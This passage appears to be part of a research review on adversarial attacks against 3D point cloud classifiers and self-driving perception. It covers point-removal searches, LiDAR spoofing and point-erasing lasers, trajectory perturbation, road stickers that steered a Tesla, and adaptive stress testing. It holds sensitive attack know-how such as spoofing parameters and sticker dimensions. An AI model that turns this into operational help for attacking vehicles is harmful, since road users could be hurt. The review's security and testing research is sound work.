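2. Find the critical set of the current cloud and rank its points by saliency. The ranking must not repeat an order until it has used all the others.
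3. Take the critical points in that order. Remove each one unless its removal would raise the network's confidence in the true class. Stop when the predicted class changes.
4. If the list runs out first, return to step 2 with the remaining points.
5. After a change of class, go through the removed points and restore each one whose return leaves the answer wrong.
6. Start again from the complete cloud with a new order, until a stopping condition chosen by the user applies.

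As an example, suppose a tiny PointNet classifies an object of six points. It computes four values per point and takes the maximum of each across all six points. It adds the first three maxima and subtracts the fourth, which counts as evidence against "car". It answers "car" if this score is at least 6, and a higher score means more confidence.

| Point | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
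| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The score is 6 + 4 + 1 − 2 = 9, so the network classifies the object as a car. Points A, C and F supply the maxima and form the critical set.

| Pass | Score before | Point tested | Score without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | A | 10 | Keep |
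| 1 | 9 | C | 8 | Remove |
| 1 | 8 | F | 7 | Remove |
| 2 | 7 | A | 8 | Keep |
| 2 | 7 | D | 6 | Remove |
| 3 | 6 | A | 7 | Keep |
| 3 | 6 | E | 4 | Remove |

Removing C makes D critical, and removing D makes E critical. After the third pass, four points are gone, the score is below 6 and the answer is wrong. ISO then tries to restore the points. Restoring C would bring the score to 8 and the answer to "car", so C stays out. With F back, the score is only 5, so F returns. Restoring D or E would bring the score to 8 or 7, so both stay out. ISO reports a failure with three points removed: C, D and E.

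### Random and adversarial removal

Wicker and Kwiatkowska trained PointNet and VoxNet on ModelNet10 and ModelNet40, which have 10 and 40 classes, and on objects from KITTI. They tested each network on 200 objects. ISO had two seconds per object on ModelNet10 and five on ModelNet40. The baseline removed points in one random order until the network made a mistake. For VoxNet, the removed elements were occupied voxels.

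| Network and data | Accuracy on complete objects | 25% removed, random | 25% removed, ISO | 50% removed, random | 50% removed, ISO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet10 | 86.1% | 84.0% | 27% | 83.0% | 5% |
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 82.5% | 79.4% | 17.9% | 78.2% | 4.1% |
| PointNet, KITTI | 73.0% | 72.5% | 49.5% | 72.0% | 37.5% |
| VoxNet, ModelNet10 | 79.8% | 72.1% | 1.0% | 66.9% | 0% |
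| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | 76.1% | 60.9% | 0% | 39.1% | 0% |
| VoxNet, KITTI | 71.5% | 55.5% | 0% | 30.0% | 0% |

On KITTI, PointNet classified 146 of the 200 objects correctly. Removing a random quarter of the points made it misclassify one of those 146, while ISO made it misclassify 47. Random removal is a poor test for such failures because it rarely removes the right combination of points. In one ModelNet40 example, ISO removed 32 of the 2,048 points representing a man in a winter coat, and PointNet classified him as a plant. Removing a random quarter of the points would remove all 32 of those less than once in 10¹⁹ attempts.

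The comparison doesn't show how much of ISO's advantage comes from the critical set, because ISO also tests each removal and restores some points, while the random baseline does neither. Applying the same testing and restoring to randomly chosen points would isolate the effect of the critical set.

The paper's abstract reports that accuracy fell to 0% after at most 6.5% of the input was removed. That result is for VoxNet on ModelNet40, the worst of the six cases. PointNet still classified 17.9% of the same dataset correctly after a quarter of the points were removed. Wicker and Kwiatkowska also write that ISO brought every model below 10% accuracy once it could remove half of the data, but their figure for PointNet on KITTI is 37.5%.

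The KITTI experiment was simpler than perception in real driving. Wicker and Kwiatkowska cut 5,000 point clouds out of hand-labelled boxes, so a human annotator had already found every object. They kept only objects with enough points to be easy to recognise, which left out sparse, distant ones. The networks had to choose between "car", "truck" and "other", so confusing a car with a truck counted as a failure, but confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist could not because both were "other". Delecki and colleagues later used ISO as a baseline on driving sequences, but had to restrict it to points inside vehicles' boxes and to 100 iterations.

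### What the two theorems establish

ISO normally reads the critical set from inside the network. In their first theorem, Wicker and Kwiatkowska state that a black-box attacker can also find PointNet's critical set if all weights in the fully connected layers are non-zero. The attacker removes one point at a time and checks whether the output changes.

If removing a point changes the output, that point is critical, because removing a non-critical point leaves the pooled vector unchanged. But removing a critical point may also leave the output unchanged, even if all weights are non-zero. PointNet's fully connected layers use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a unit multiplies a pooled value by 0.5, subtracts 3 and applies ReLU. If the pooled value falls from 5 to 4, the unit returns zero both times. Changes in several pooled values can also cancel out. No choice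 of weights can prevent this entirely, because any continuous function from 1,024 values to three confidences gives some different vectors the same output.

Such exact coincidences are probably rare in a network with hundreds of units. On KITTI, the black-box version of ISO matched the white-box accuracy at every reported level of removal. But the attacker needs precise confidences, because if the system returns only a class label or rounds its confidences, most critical points will appear to have no effect.

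Black-box attacks also take longer. With access to PointNet's internals, one run is enough to find all the critical points, whereas the removal test needs a query for every point, about 2,000 for a ModelNet cloud. On KITTI objects, the mean time to a final adversarial example rose from 5.06 to 24.28 seconds for PointNet, but only from 1.16 to 1.44 seconds for VoxNet.

According to the second theorem, ISO finds the smallest possible failure if it tries every order of the critical points. The proof relies on the search reaching every possible removal and on the restoration step trimming the result. But step 3 rejects any removal that raises confidence in the true class, so the search isn't exhaustive.

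The six-point object is a counterexample. Removing only A and B gives a score of 0 + 4 + 1 − 0 = 5, a failure with two removals instead of three. ISO can't find this pair in any order. While B remains, removing A lowers the first maximum by 1 and the fourth by 2, so the score rises and ISO keeps A. B then supplies no maximum, so ISO never tests removing B.

ISO can also miss the only failure. If the first values of A and B were 8 and 7 instead of 6 and 5, the score would still be 6 after the loss of C, D, E and F. The network would then fail only if both A and B were missing, and ISO would not find that failure.

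Dropping the rule would solve the problem in this example, because B becomes critical once A is gone. It would not be enough for a cloud with exact duplicate points, because removing one copy leaves the pooled vector unchanged, so neither copy counts as critical under Wicker and Kwiatkowska's definition. The algorithm would also have to store its smallest result, since the printed version discards each result before trying a new order.

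Even a corrected version could not finish on a real object, because a set of 450 critical points has about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible orders. The ModelNet experiments stopped after two or five seconds, so the networks may be less robust than they appear in the table.

### Choosing points by gradient

Points like A, which count against the correct answer, also occur in real networks. Zheng and colleagues found them with a saliency score that estimates how much removing each point would raise the network's error. A point is either present or absent, so removal has no gradient. They therefore approximated removal by moving the point towards the centre of the cloud, where it should reveal little about the object's shape. To check the approximation, they compared thousands of pairs of clouds, deleting 100 of 1,024 points in one and moving the same points to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both clouds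 the same class in more than 95% of pairs.

The score of point i is

sᵢ = −(∂L/∂rᵢ) · rᵢ¹⁺ᵅ,

where L is the error measured against the true class, rᵢ is the point's distance from the centre and α is a scaling factor, which they set to 1. A positive score means that moving the point inwards raises the error. If the gradient is −0.1 for two points at distances of 0.5 and 1, their scores are 0.025 and 0.1, so the outer point counts four times as much. A single backward pass through the network gives the scores of all points. Zheng and colleagues removed the five highest-scoring points, recalculated the scores for the rest and repeated the process. (The printed algorithm swaps the labels for high and low scores.)

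They removed 200 of 1,024 points from ModelNet40 objects in this way. PointNet's accuracy dropped to 44.3%, compared with 87.7% after random removal. Accuracy stayed higher for two later networks that also process local groups of neighbouring points, dropping to 58.5% for PointNet++ and 64.2% for DGCNN.

Zheng and colleagues also tried removing the critical points that supplied the most maxima, which left PointNet's accuracy at 58.1%. The gradient probably did better because counting maxima doesn't measure how much each one matters to the class. In the six-point example, A supplies two maxima, more than any other point, yet removing it alone makes the correct answer more secure.

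When they removed the lowest-scoring points instead, PointNet's accuracy rose to 91.4%, above the 87 to 89% it maintained under random removal. Many objects therefore contain points whose removal helps the network, and ISO's rule forbids removing them. This method can't improve a classifier in use, because calculating the scores requires the correct answer.

These results can't be ranked against ISO's because Zheng and colleagues used smaller clouds, trained their own networks and always removed a fixed number of points (19.5% of each cloud), whereas ISO searches for the fewest removals that suffice to cause a failure. Their method needs much less computation per removal but requires white-box access.

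Some of the resulting errors are also reasonable, because the removed points tend to form whole parts, such as the base of a lamp. Zheng and colleagues report that people also mistook several of the thinned clouds for other objects. This may be why clouds thinned to fool PointNet also reduced the accuracy of PointNet++ and DGCNN. A lamp without its base is a poor test of robustness, because it has lost the information that identified it. Counting removed points, as ISO does, doesn't exclude such cases.

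The method became a standard test. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) lists two versions of it, Drop100 and Drop200, which remove 100 and 200 points, as popular attacks. *InfoCons* (2025) compares a newer way of finding critical points with Zheng and colleagues' scores, in tests that remove 10 to 500 points on eight models.

### Shifting and adding points

Xiang and colleagues ruled out removing points so that the points would still cover the object's surface. Like Szegedy and colleagues' attack on images, their white-box attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and an error. In their attack, the error is how far a chosen wrong class scores below the highest-scoring other class. They use a binary search over the weight to look for the smallest perturbation that makes the model pick the chosen class.

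They attacked 250 ModelNet40 objects, trying to make the classifier mistake each one for each of nine wrong classes. Shifting points succeeded in all 2,250 cases. The average L2 norm of the shifts was 0.30 over 1,024 points, in a cloud scaled to a ball of radius 1. If spread evenly, this would move each point by about 0.0095, or roughly 2.4 cm on a car 4.5 m long. This is close to the ±2 cm accuracy of the nuScenes LiDAR, but the attack coordinates the shifts, whereas most sensor errors would partly cancel out.

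To add points, Xiang and colleagues placed new ones at the positions of critical points and used an optimiser to move them. Points that barely moved didn't count as additions. The attack needed an average of 51 scattered points when it minimised the Chamfer measure and 88 when it minimised the Hausdorff distance. They also added points in compact clusters of 32, starting where critical points of the wrong class lay close together. One cluster succeeded in 78.8% of cases, two in 98.2% and three in 99.3%. A single cluster was hard to hide because its average width was more than a quarter of the ball's diameter. When the additions had to resemble miniature aeroplanes, to represent small drones hovering near the object, the corresponding success rates were 54.6%, 93.8% and 97.3%.

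Few of these perturbations worked on other networks. The shifted clouds fooled PointNet++ in 3.9% of cases and DGCNN in 1.9%, even when any wrong class counted as a success. They fooled a second PointNet, trained from different starting weights, in only 5.5% of cases. An attacker who computes small shifts on a substitute model therefore can't expect them to work on the original. Three added clusters transferred better and fooled the second PointNet in 48.3% of cases and DGCNN in 16.9%.

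Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, found that attacks based on small shifts are easily defeated by some filters that delete outliers or the most salient points before classification. Such filters can delete a point that an attacker has moved or added, but they can't restore one that is missing.

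## Perturbations made in the physical world, 2019 to 2026

The attacks on single objects moved, deleted or added points in a computer's memory. On a road, an attacker can make such changes only through a sensor, which rules most of them out. The attacker can shine light into a LiDAR, place an object in its beams, falsify the car's estimate of its own motion or put markings in front of a camera. Each method leaves only a few quantities to choose, so the search is far smaller than if the attacker could change points or pixels freely.

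### What light can change in a scan

Spoofing works because many LiDARs can't distinguish their own echoes from pulses that another laser sends at the right moment. The delay of a false pulse sets the distance of the false point, but the point's direction has to match one of the sensor's beams. The sensor also receives the false pulses only while it faces roughly towards the attacking laser, so the false points fall within a narrow sector.

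Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, measured these limits on a spinning LiDAR with 16 beams. They could place about 100 false points across all 16 beams and 8° horizontally, of which about 60 appeared reliably. Shin and colleagues had earlier reached ten points in a single line. At a distance of 5 m, 8° covers about 70 cm, so a spoofer with these limits can't reproduce the full width of a car (about 1.8 m) at close range.

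The number of points an attack can inject has since grown. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 laser method that injects up to 4,200 points and a 2025 method that injects 16,000 through electromagnetic interference.

### Adv-LiDAR and the failure of blind spoofing

Cao and colleagues tried to make Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, report an obstacle just in front of the car. Apollo divides the ground around the car into 512 × 512 cells and describes the points in each cell with eight features, such as their number, mean height and maximum height. A neural network uses these features to give each cell a probability of belonging to an obstacle ("objectness") and a confidence score ("positiveness"). Apollo then groups the cells whose objectness exceeds 0.5 and drops any group whose average positiveness is below 0.1.

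They first tried spoofing without any search. They replayed recorded spoofing patterns, injected them in 100 directions around the car, and tried 100 random patterns of 160 points at distances of 4 to 6 m. Apollo reported no obstacle in any test. The random patterns contained more than twice as many points as the spoofer could place reliably, so the number of points alone wasn't enough to make Apollo report an obstacle.

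Their method, Adv-LiDAR, searches for an arrangement that the network accepts. Sixty free points would have 180 coordinates. Instead, Adv-LiDAR takes a pattern recorded from a real spoofed sensor and changes it as a whole, with three parameters: a rotation θ around the sensor, a shift τ towards or away from it and a height factor s. Each point (x, y, z) of the pattern moves to

x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ + τ,
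y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ,
z′ = s·z.

This keeps the search close to patterns the equipment had produced. It also leaves out many feasible patterns, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, so their success rates may understate what the same spoofer could achieve.

The search minimises a loss summed over all cells:

Σ (1 − positiveness × objectness) × weight.

The weight is highest where the false obstacle should appear and falls off around it. A cell contributes 0.94 times its weight if its two scores are 0.2 and 0.3, but only 0.19 times if both rise to 0.9. To obtain gradients, Cao and colleagues also had to express how real and false points combine in a cell. For example, counts add up, while mean heights combine in proportion to the counts.

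Adam, a standard optimiser, often got stuck because the loss changed little over large distances but was jagged over short ones. Small steps ended in the nearest dip, and large steps followed misleading local slopes. With so few parameters, trying many starting points takes little compute. Cao and colleagues took n rotations and n shifts, spread evenly over the target area, and ran the optimiser from each of the n² combinations.

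The tests used 300 scans from a 30-second drive in Sunnyvale, California, and tried to make an obstacle appear 2 to 8 m ahead. Averaged over attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points, the sampling raised the success rate from 18.9% to 43.3%. The paper calls this a 2.65-fold improvement, but by these figures the increase is 2.3-fold. The often-quoted success rate of about 75% applies only to attacks with 60 points.

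A pattern computed for one scan also has to work on later scans, because the car moves. Cao and colleagues reused each successful 60-point pattern on the following 15 scans, about 1.5 seconds of driving, and it still worked more than 75% of the time on average. This test excluded the patterns that had failed at the start. Including them would lower the rate to roughly 56%.

In one successful attack, 20 fake points were enough to make Apollo detect an obstacle of 283 points. The rest were real reflections from the ground. Apollo described each cell with a few summary features, which lost much of the height information that distinguishes a flat road from a car. Cao and colleagues therefore recommended removing ground reflections before detection.

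Adv-LiDAR needs white-box access to Apollo. Cao and colleagues also recorded the false points indoors and added them to existing scans by computer, so they didn't show that anyone could aim a spoofer at a moving car.

### Occlusion in place of search

In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) made 20 such patterns that fooled a later version of Apollo. None of them fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN, two detectors that process point clouds differently.

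They used occlusion to explain why 60 points could pass for a nearby car, when a real one produces about 2,000. A car behind another car may return only a few dozen points, and detectors learn from such examples that a small cluster can be a car. But they don't check whether anything stands in front of the cluster, so all three detectors accepted a few dozen points as a car a few metres away with nothing blocking it, although a whole car in plain view at that distance would return far more.

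This weakness made gradients unnecessary. Sun and colleagues simulated the points that a LiDAR would record from a 3D model of a car partly hidden by other objects, and kept the patterns that a spoofer could reproduce. Their improved spoofer could produce 200 points within 10°, but 60 were enough for success rates above 80% on all three detectors, in tests on about 15,000 KITTI scans. The attacker needs no access to the model and doesn't have to compute a new pattern for every scan.

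The same physical rule provides a defence. A real car blocks the laser beams, so few points should lie behind its visible surface. A sparse fake lets most beams through to the road or objects behind it. CARLO, which Sun and colleagues built to detect fakes, measures the free space inside each proposed box and checks where the points in that direction lie. It works with existing detectors and reduced the attacks' mean success rate to 5.5%. SVF, a new network design, adds a view of the scan from the sensor's position, where occlusion is visible, and reduced the rate to 2.3%.

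### Removing a whole sector

*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) used false echoes to make real LiDAR points disappear. A spinning LiDAR usually keeps only the strongest echo of each beam, and the sensor or the driving software discards echoes from very close range. A strong false echo in that range therefore replaces the real one and is then discarded itself. The attack evaded CARLO, which checks for false points, because it left a gap and no false object to examine.

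An attacker who works this way can't remove individual points, which Iterative Salience Occlusion can do. The light clears a continuous sector, so the attacker can choose only the sector's direction and width. Cao and colleagues cleared up to 45° indoors. In one-degree steps, that gives 360 × 45 = 16,200 possible attacks, compared with about 10³⁰ subsets of an object with 100 points. Some failures that the digital searches found by removing very few points can't be reproduced this way, because those points are scattered among others that would vanish too.

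Cao and colleagues simulated the attack on 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles from KITTI, at distances of 6 to 28 m, to find the width each detector tolerates. Apollo's detector had recognised all 200 objects with high confidence.

| Result | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's confidence falls below its threshold | 3° | 15° |
| PointPillars' confidence falls below its threshold | 2° | 6° |
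| No points of the object remain | 8° | 24° |

The detectors missed objects long before every point on them was removed. Adding a camera helped little. A 4° gap in the point cloud cut the share of pedestrians detected from 73% to 4% for Frustum-ConvNet and from 80% to 4% for AVOD, two models that combine images and LiDAR. For the driving software Autoware, the share fell from 63% to 4%. Autoware confirms an object only if the camera's and the LiDAR's detections overlap by at least half, so a clear camera image can't make up for missing LiDAR points.

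Cao and colleagues also tested the attack outdoors, where daylight and distance weakened it. In the test closest to driving, a car approached a traffic cone from 5 m away at about 5 km/h while a tracking system aimed the light at the car's LiDAR. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points in 92.7% of cases and all of them in 83.6%. This shows that someone can hit a slowly moving sensor at short range, but not that the same equipment would work at road speed. The 92.7% figure refers to the removal of points, not to missed detections.

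They also proposed two ways to detect such gaps. The better one recognised all the attacks in their tests and raised a false alarm in 0.02% of normal cases. If that rate applies to each scan, a LiDAR that scans ten times per second would produce a false alarm about every eight minutes.

### Newer sensors and current detectors

All three teams had tested the same LiDAR model, which fires its beams in a fixed order and with fixed timing. According to the Adv-LiDAR study, the attack would probably extend to more advanced sensors of similar design, and unpredictable timing might defend against it. Some newer sensors have this feature, and Sato and colleagues (2024) showed in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* that it breaks a central assumption of the earlier attacks, because an attacker who can't predict the pulses can't put false points in chosen places. Attacks that remove real points proved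 harder to stop, because a rapid stream of pulses can disrupt real echoes without being timed to match each one.

In 2025 Sato and colleagues followed this with an adaptive version that sends pulses only while the sensor scans the target. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack removed all the points in a sector 20° wide and 90% of the points in sectors 50° and 60° wide. It doesn't start in every scan because the attacker's equipment sometimes fails to detect the LiDAR's pulses.

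ATLAS, which Zhang and colleagues released in June 2026, applies these measured rates to 195 recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset. To inject a false vehicle, it copies a real vehicle's points into another scan, 15 to 20 m ahead of the car, and deletes the points that the false vehicle would hide. The smallest attacks add 100 to 200 points and the largest add 500 to 1,000. Each attack lasts about three seconds and is followed by an equal pause. Zhang and colleagues tested nine detectors published between 2021 and 2026. The four below cover the main designs. Precision is each detector's score on unperturbed data, out of 100.

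| Detector | Input | Precision | Smallest injection succeeds | Largest injection succeeds | 20° removal succeeds | 60° removal succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | One scan | 65.7 | 11% | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | Camera and LiDAR | 68.6 | 11% | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| MSF-8f | Eight scans | 74.4 | 14% | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 scans | 74.9 | 14% | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The smallest injections in the table keep the false vehicle at a constant distance from the car, while the largest keep it stationary on the road.

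Removal appears far more dangerous than injection partly because of how ATLAS scores detections. It counts a box as a match only if its overlap with the annotated box is at least 0.7. For a car 4.5 m long, a shift of about 80 cm along its length fails this test. ATLAS therefore counts a hidden car as missed even if the detector still reports it, but 80 cm too far forward. The same error in the position of a phantom car makes the injection count as a failed attack.

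The wider removals are less effective because they leave a tenth of the points in place, which was enough for PTT to find half of the targets. This matters for interpreting the moving-car experiment of 2022, because removing 90% of an object's points doesn't guarantee that a detector will miss it. The comparison is loose, though, since a tenth of a nearby vehicle's points can be dozens, while the traffic cone had only about 70 to 120 in total.

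Detectors that scored better on ordinary data tended to resist removal better but injection worse. The use of several scans helps explain the resistance to removal, but detectors that use them still rely mainly on the latest one. A version of CenterPoint that uses four scans missed about 47% of targets when only the latest scan had a 40° gap, about 90% when all four had the gap, and about 15% when only the three older scans had it.

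Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness against injection to a common training method. To show a network more vehicles, developers copy the points of vehicles from one scan into another, often without checking whether real objects would hide them. The network thus learns to accept the kind of pasted vehicle that an attacker injects. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. When they added a memory of occupied space to one detector, PHiM, injection became more successful in five of six settings. They infer that memory isn't the remedy and that training is the likelier cause. Training the same network with and without pasted vehicles would test the explanation directly.

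ATLAS is also a simulation, and Zhang and colleagues say it still needs checking against real spoofing equipment. Its injection results matter most for cars whose LiDAR has predictable timing.

### Objects on the road and errors in the car's own path

An attacker can also change a scan without sending any light, because a solid object produces real echoes. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu and colleagues (2020) searched for shapes that hide a car from the detector when placed on the car's roof. They described each shape by a mesh, a surface made of small flat faces. The object mainly adds points above the roof, and these added points cause the detector to fail, while most of the car's own points should remain in the scan. Unlike false echoes, the added points are consistent with occlusion, and randomised pulse timing doesn't affect them.

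These shapes are difficult to manufacture. A mesh with 100 corners has 300 coordinates, and Cao and colleagues argue that building such shapes requires extreme accuracy. Zhu and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by searching for positions where ordinary objects mislead the detector, without changing the objects' shapes. For two objects, the search covers only six coordinates.

An attacker might also distort a car's point cloud by falsifying satellite positioning signals, which can introduce errors into the car's estimated trajectory. A LiDAR on a car travelling at 30 m/s moves 1.5 m during a 0.05-second rotation, so it measures the points of one scan from different places. The car's software uses the estimated trajectory to shift those points into a common frame. Li, Wen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* that an error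 in the trajectory therefore becomes an error in the point cloud.

Li and colleagues divided each scan into 100 slices and used gradients to search for a small error in the car's position and orientation for each slice. They limited the displacement to 10 cm and the change in each entry of the rotation matrix to 0.01. Unlike a displacement, a rotation moves distant points more than near ones. An error of 0.01 moves a point at a range of 40 m by up to 40 cm.

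On nuScenes data, PointRCNN's average precision for the easiest cars was 47.44 out of 100. Errors in displacement alone reduced it to 11.72, errors in rotation alone to 2.35, and both together to 0.19. The combined errors also reduced mean precision over ten classes from 35.4 to 14.8 for a variant of PointPillars that was not used in the search.

Most of this damage didn't require a search. Random errors in position and rotation reduced PointRCNN's precision to 5.66, accounting for about 88% of the full drop. Li and colleagues drew these errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, so about a third of the displacements exceeded the attack's limit, which made the baseline harsher. Even so, the result is at least as relevant to safety engineers as to security researchers, since positioning errors also occur without an attacker.

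The strongest attack implies motion that a real car is unlikely to make. Li and colleagues had annotations only every half second, so they treated a scan as lasting 0.5 seconds. Each slice then lasts 5 milliseconds, and a change from −10 cm to +10 cm between neighbouring slices implies a speed of 40 m/s on top of the car's own. In a real scan of 0.05 seconds, the same change would imply 400 m/s. Positioning software that also uses motion sensors should reject such jumps.

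A smoother, more credible version describes the displacement in each direction with a cubic curve, which takes 12 numbers instead of 300. It still lowered precision to 12.51. Li and colleagues computed all these errors on recorded data and didn't falsify any positioning signals.

### Markings that steer a car

Camera attacks can benefit from the same reduction. In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues studied how the Autopilot software of a Tesla Model S detects lane markings. The team included researchers from Keen Security Lab at the Chinese company Tencent. The team could feed altered camera images into the lane detector and read its output, but treated the network as a black box.

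The camera image has 1280 × 960 pixels, or about 1.2 million. Jing and colleagues didn't search over them individually. They described a bright stripe on the road by its length, width, distance ahead, sideways position and brightness, then calculated which pixels it would change. This leaves five numbers, four of which someone can measure with a tape on the road. The search maximises

visibility of the false lane in the output / visibility of the stripe in the image.

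The denominator is the total increase in brightness over all changed pixels, so a short, faint stripe scores well if the software still reports a clear lane.

They compared five search methods that need no gradients. The best was particle swarm optimisation, in which each candidate stripe in a group moves towards the best settings it has found and the best the whole group has found. In five scenes, the winning stripes were 1 to 5 cm wide and 59 to 133 cm long. They raised the brightness of the road by only 7 to 28 on a scale of 255.

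In the second stage, Jing and colleagues put white stickers on a real road. A single sticker 1 cm wide and 1.5 m long made the software report a lane as the car approached from 15 m to 3 m. This partly answers Lu and colleagues' objection that perturbations fail as a camera moves, because the sticker kept its effect over most of the approach. The team couldn't set the stickers' brightness precisely outdoors, and white stickers contrast strongly with the road, so the experiment doesn't show that the faintest digital stripes would work on a real road.

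They then placed stickers at a junction where the normal lane lines stop. The car, steering itself at about 40 km/h, followed the false lane 5.1 m sideways into the oncoming lane. Jing and colleagues give no success rate over repeated drives, and the car ran software from 2018, so the result can't be applied to current Teslas. It does show that markings found by searching digital images can change the path of a commercial car. Tesla confirmed that the markings could change the car's behaviour and said that drivers must pay full attention while the system steers.

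## Searching for the most likely sequence of disturbances, 2022

Rain affects every scan for as long as it lasts, whereas an attacker with a laser chooses the target and the moment. Most of the changes rain makes to a point cloud are harmless. A tester who wants to know when rain makes a car lose track of another vehicle therefore has to search over sequences of scans, and needs some measure of which sequences are plausible. In 2022, Delecki and colleagues built such a search by adapting a method engineers had developed to test aircraft collision warnings.

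### A decision process for causing failures

The method uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. An agent, which here is a search program, chooses an action in each state to maximize the total reward. Under the Markov property, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A discount factor between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less.

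Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve an agent's choices by trial and error, usually trains the agent to do a job well. In adaptive stress testing (AST), the agent instead controls the disturbances around a system and tries to make that system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the full account of a method that first appeared in 2015. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ the state, the agent's task is to

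maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T), subject to the last state being a failure.

The reward for each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so that the rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. For example, three disturbances with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, which add up to about −4.61, the logarithm of 0.01. These logarithms are measured in nats, and a decrease of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7. Lee and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 so that every step counts in full.

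A run that ends in a failure receives a fixed bonus, and a run that ends without one receives a penalty. The difference between the two must exceed any log-likelihood the agent could gain by avoiding failure. If a failure's log-likelihood is 80 nats lower than a harmless run's and the difference is only 50, the agent gets a higher total reward by causing no failure. For aircraft, Lee and colleagues set the penalty equal to the miss distance, the smallest separation between the aircraft during the run, so harmless runs that come closer to a collision are penalized less. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) instead describes the aircraft problem with an infinite penalty, which prevents the agent from preferring harmless runs but penalizes all of them equally.

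The internal state of many simulators can't be accessed. Lee and colleagues, for instance, received the aircraft software as a compiled program, so they let the agent choose random seeds, the numbers that determine what a random number generator produces. The same seed in the same situation always gives the same disturbance, so a list of seeds replays a run exactly and can replace the hidden state. All seeds are equally likely, but the simulator turns them into disturbances that follow the probability model, so common disturbances appear more often than rare ones. However, neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can't improve a promising disturbance by changing it slightly.

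Lee and colleagues searched over the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which most often tries the branches that have given good results. With so many seeds, an ordinary tree search would try a new one on every visit and never learn which were good. Progressive widening prevents this by limiting the number of branches at each point in the tree. In the aircraft tests, a point with N visits could have about 0.5 × N^0.85 branches. This limit allows 25 branches after 100 visits and 320 after 2,000, so an average branch receives four to six visits.

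### What stress testing found before it reached perception

The first target was ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft come too close. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of it for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, while random simulation found none in the same computing time.

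The search found 25 failures among 100 encounters between three aircraft. In some, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three ended up with the same instruction. The developers already knew of this fault, so finding it is good evidence that the method detects real problems.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side with the same seeds and rewarded failures that occurred in only one of them. In 2,700 encounters for each comparison, they found 28 failures specific to ACAS X and 39 specific to TCAS. The same technique could show whether an update to a car's perception software introduces new failures, but Delecki and colleagues did not use it.

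The likelihoods in these tests are useful mainly for ranking failures. Lee and colleagues report a likelihood of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one encounter, but this is a probability density, not the chance that the encounter will happen. The ranking also depends on the simulator. In some failures, a pilot suddenly steered towards a nearby aircraft. Lee and colleagues consider these cases even rarer than their model implies, because the simulator did not include the early alerts that make pilots aware of other traffic.

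Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The agent controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of them. The reward used each action's distance from the average action, scaled by how much that action normally varies, instead of a probability. Koren and colleagues solved the problem with both MCTS and deep reinforcement learning.

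In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision, so the search found nothing for the car's designers to fix. In the other scenario, the car ignored people until they had stepped off the kerb. The remedy is to make it monitor the pavement as well.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) identified two general faults in the search. It tends to find failures that the car can't avoid and to return the same failure repeatedly. They showed both faults in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. All 25 failures that the search returned happened because a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped.

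To counter the repetition, they rewarded each new failure for its distance from the paths of earlier ones.

| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Cars come too close to each other | 0 | 6 |

To counter unavoidable failures, Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that specify safe distances and when a car must brake. A collision counted only if the car had broken these rules for more than a chosen share of the time. In a test with one pedestrian, the original search mostly found collisions in which the car had done nothing wrong. With the new reward, the car had broken the rules in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time. Corso and colleagues tested the two remedies separately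 and left combining them to future work. Rewarding variety alone didn't remove the unavoidable cases, which still made up 15 of the 25 in the table.

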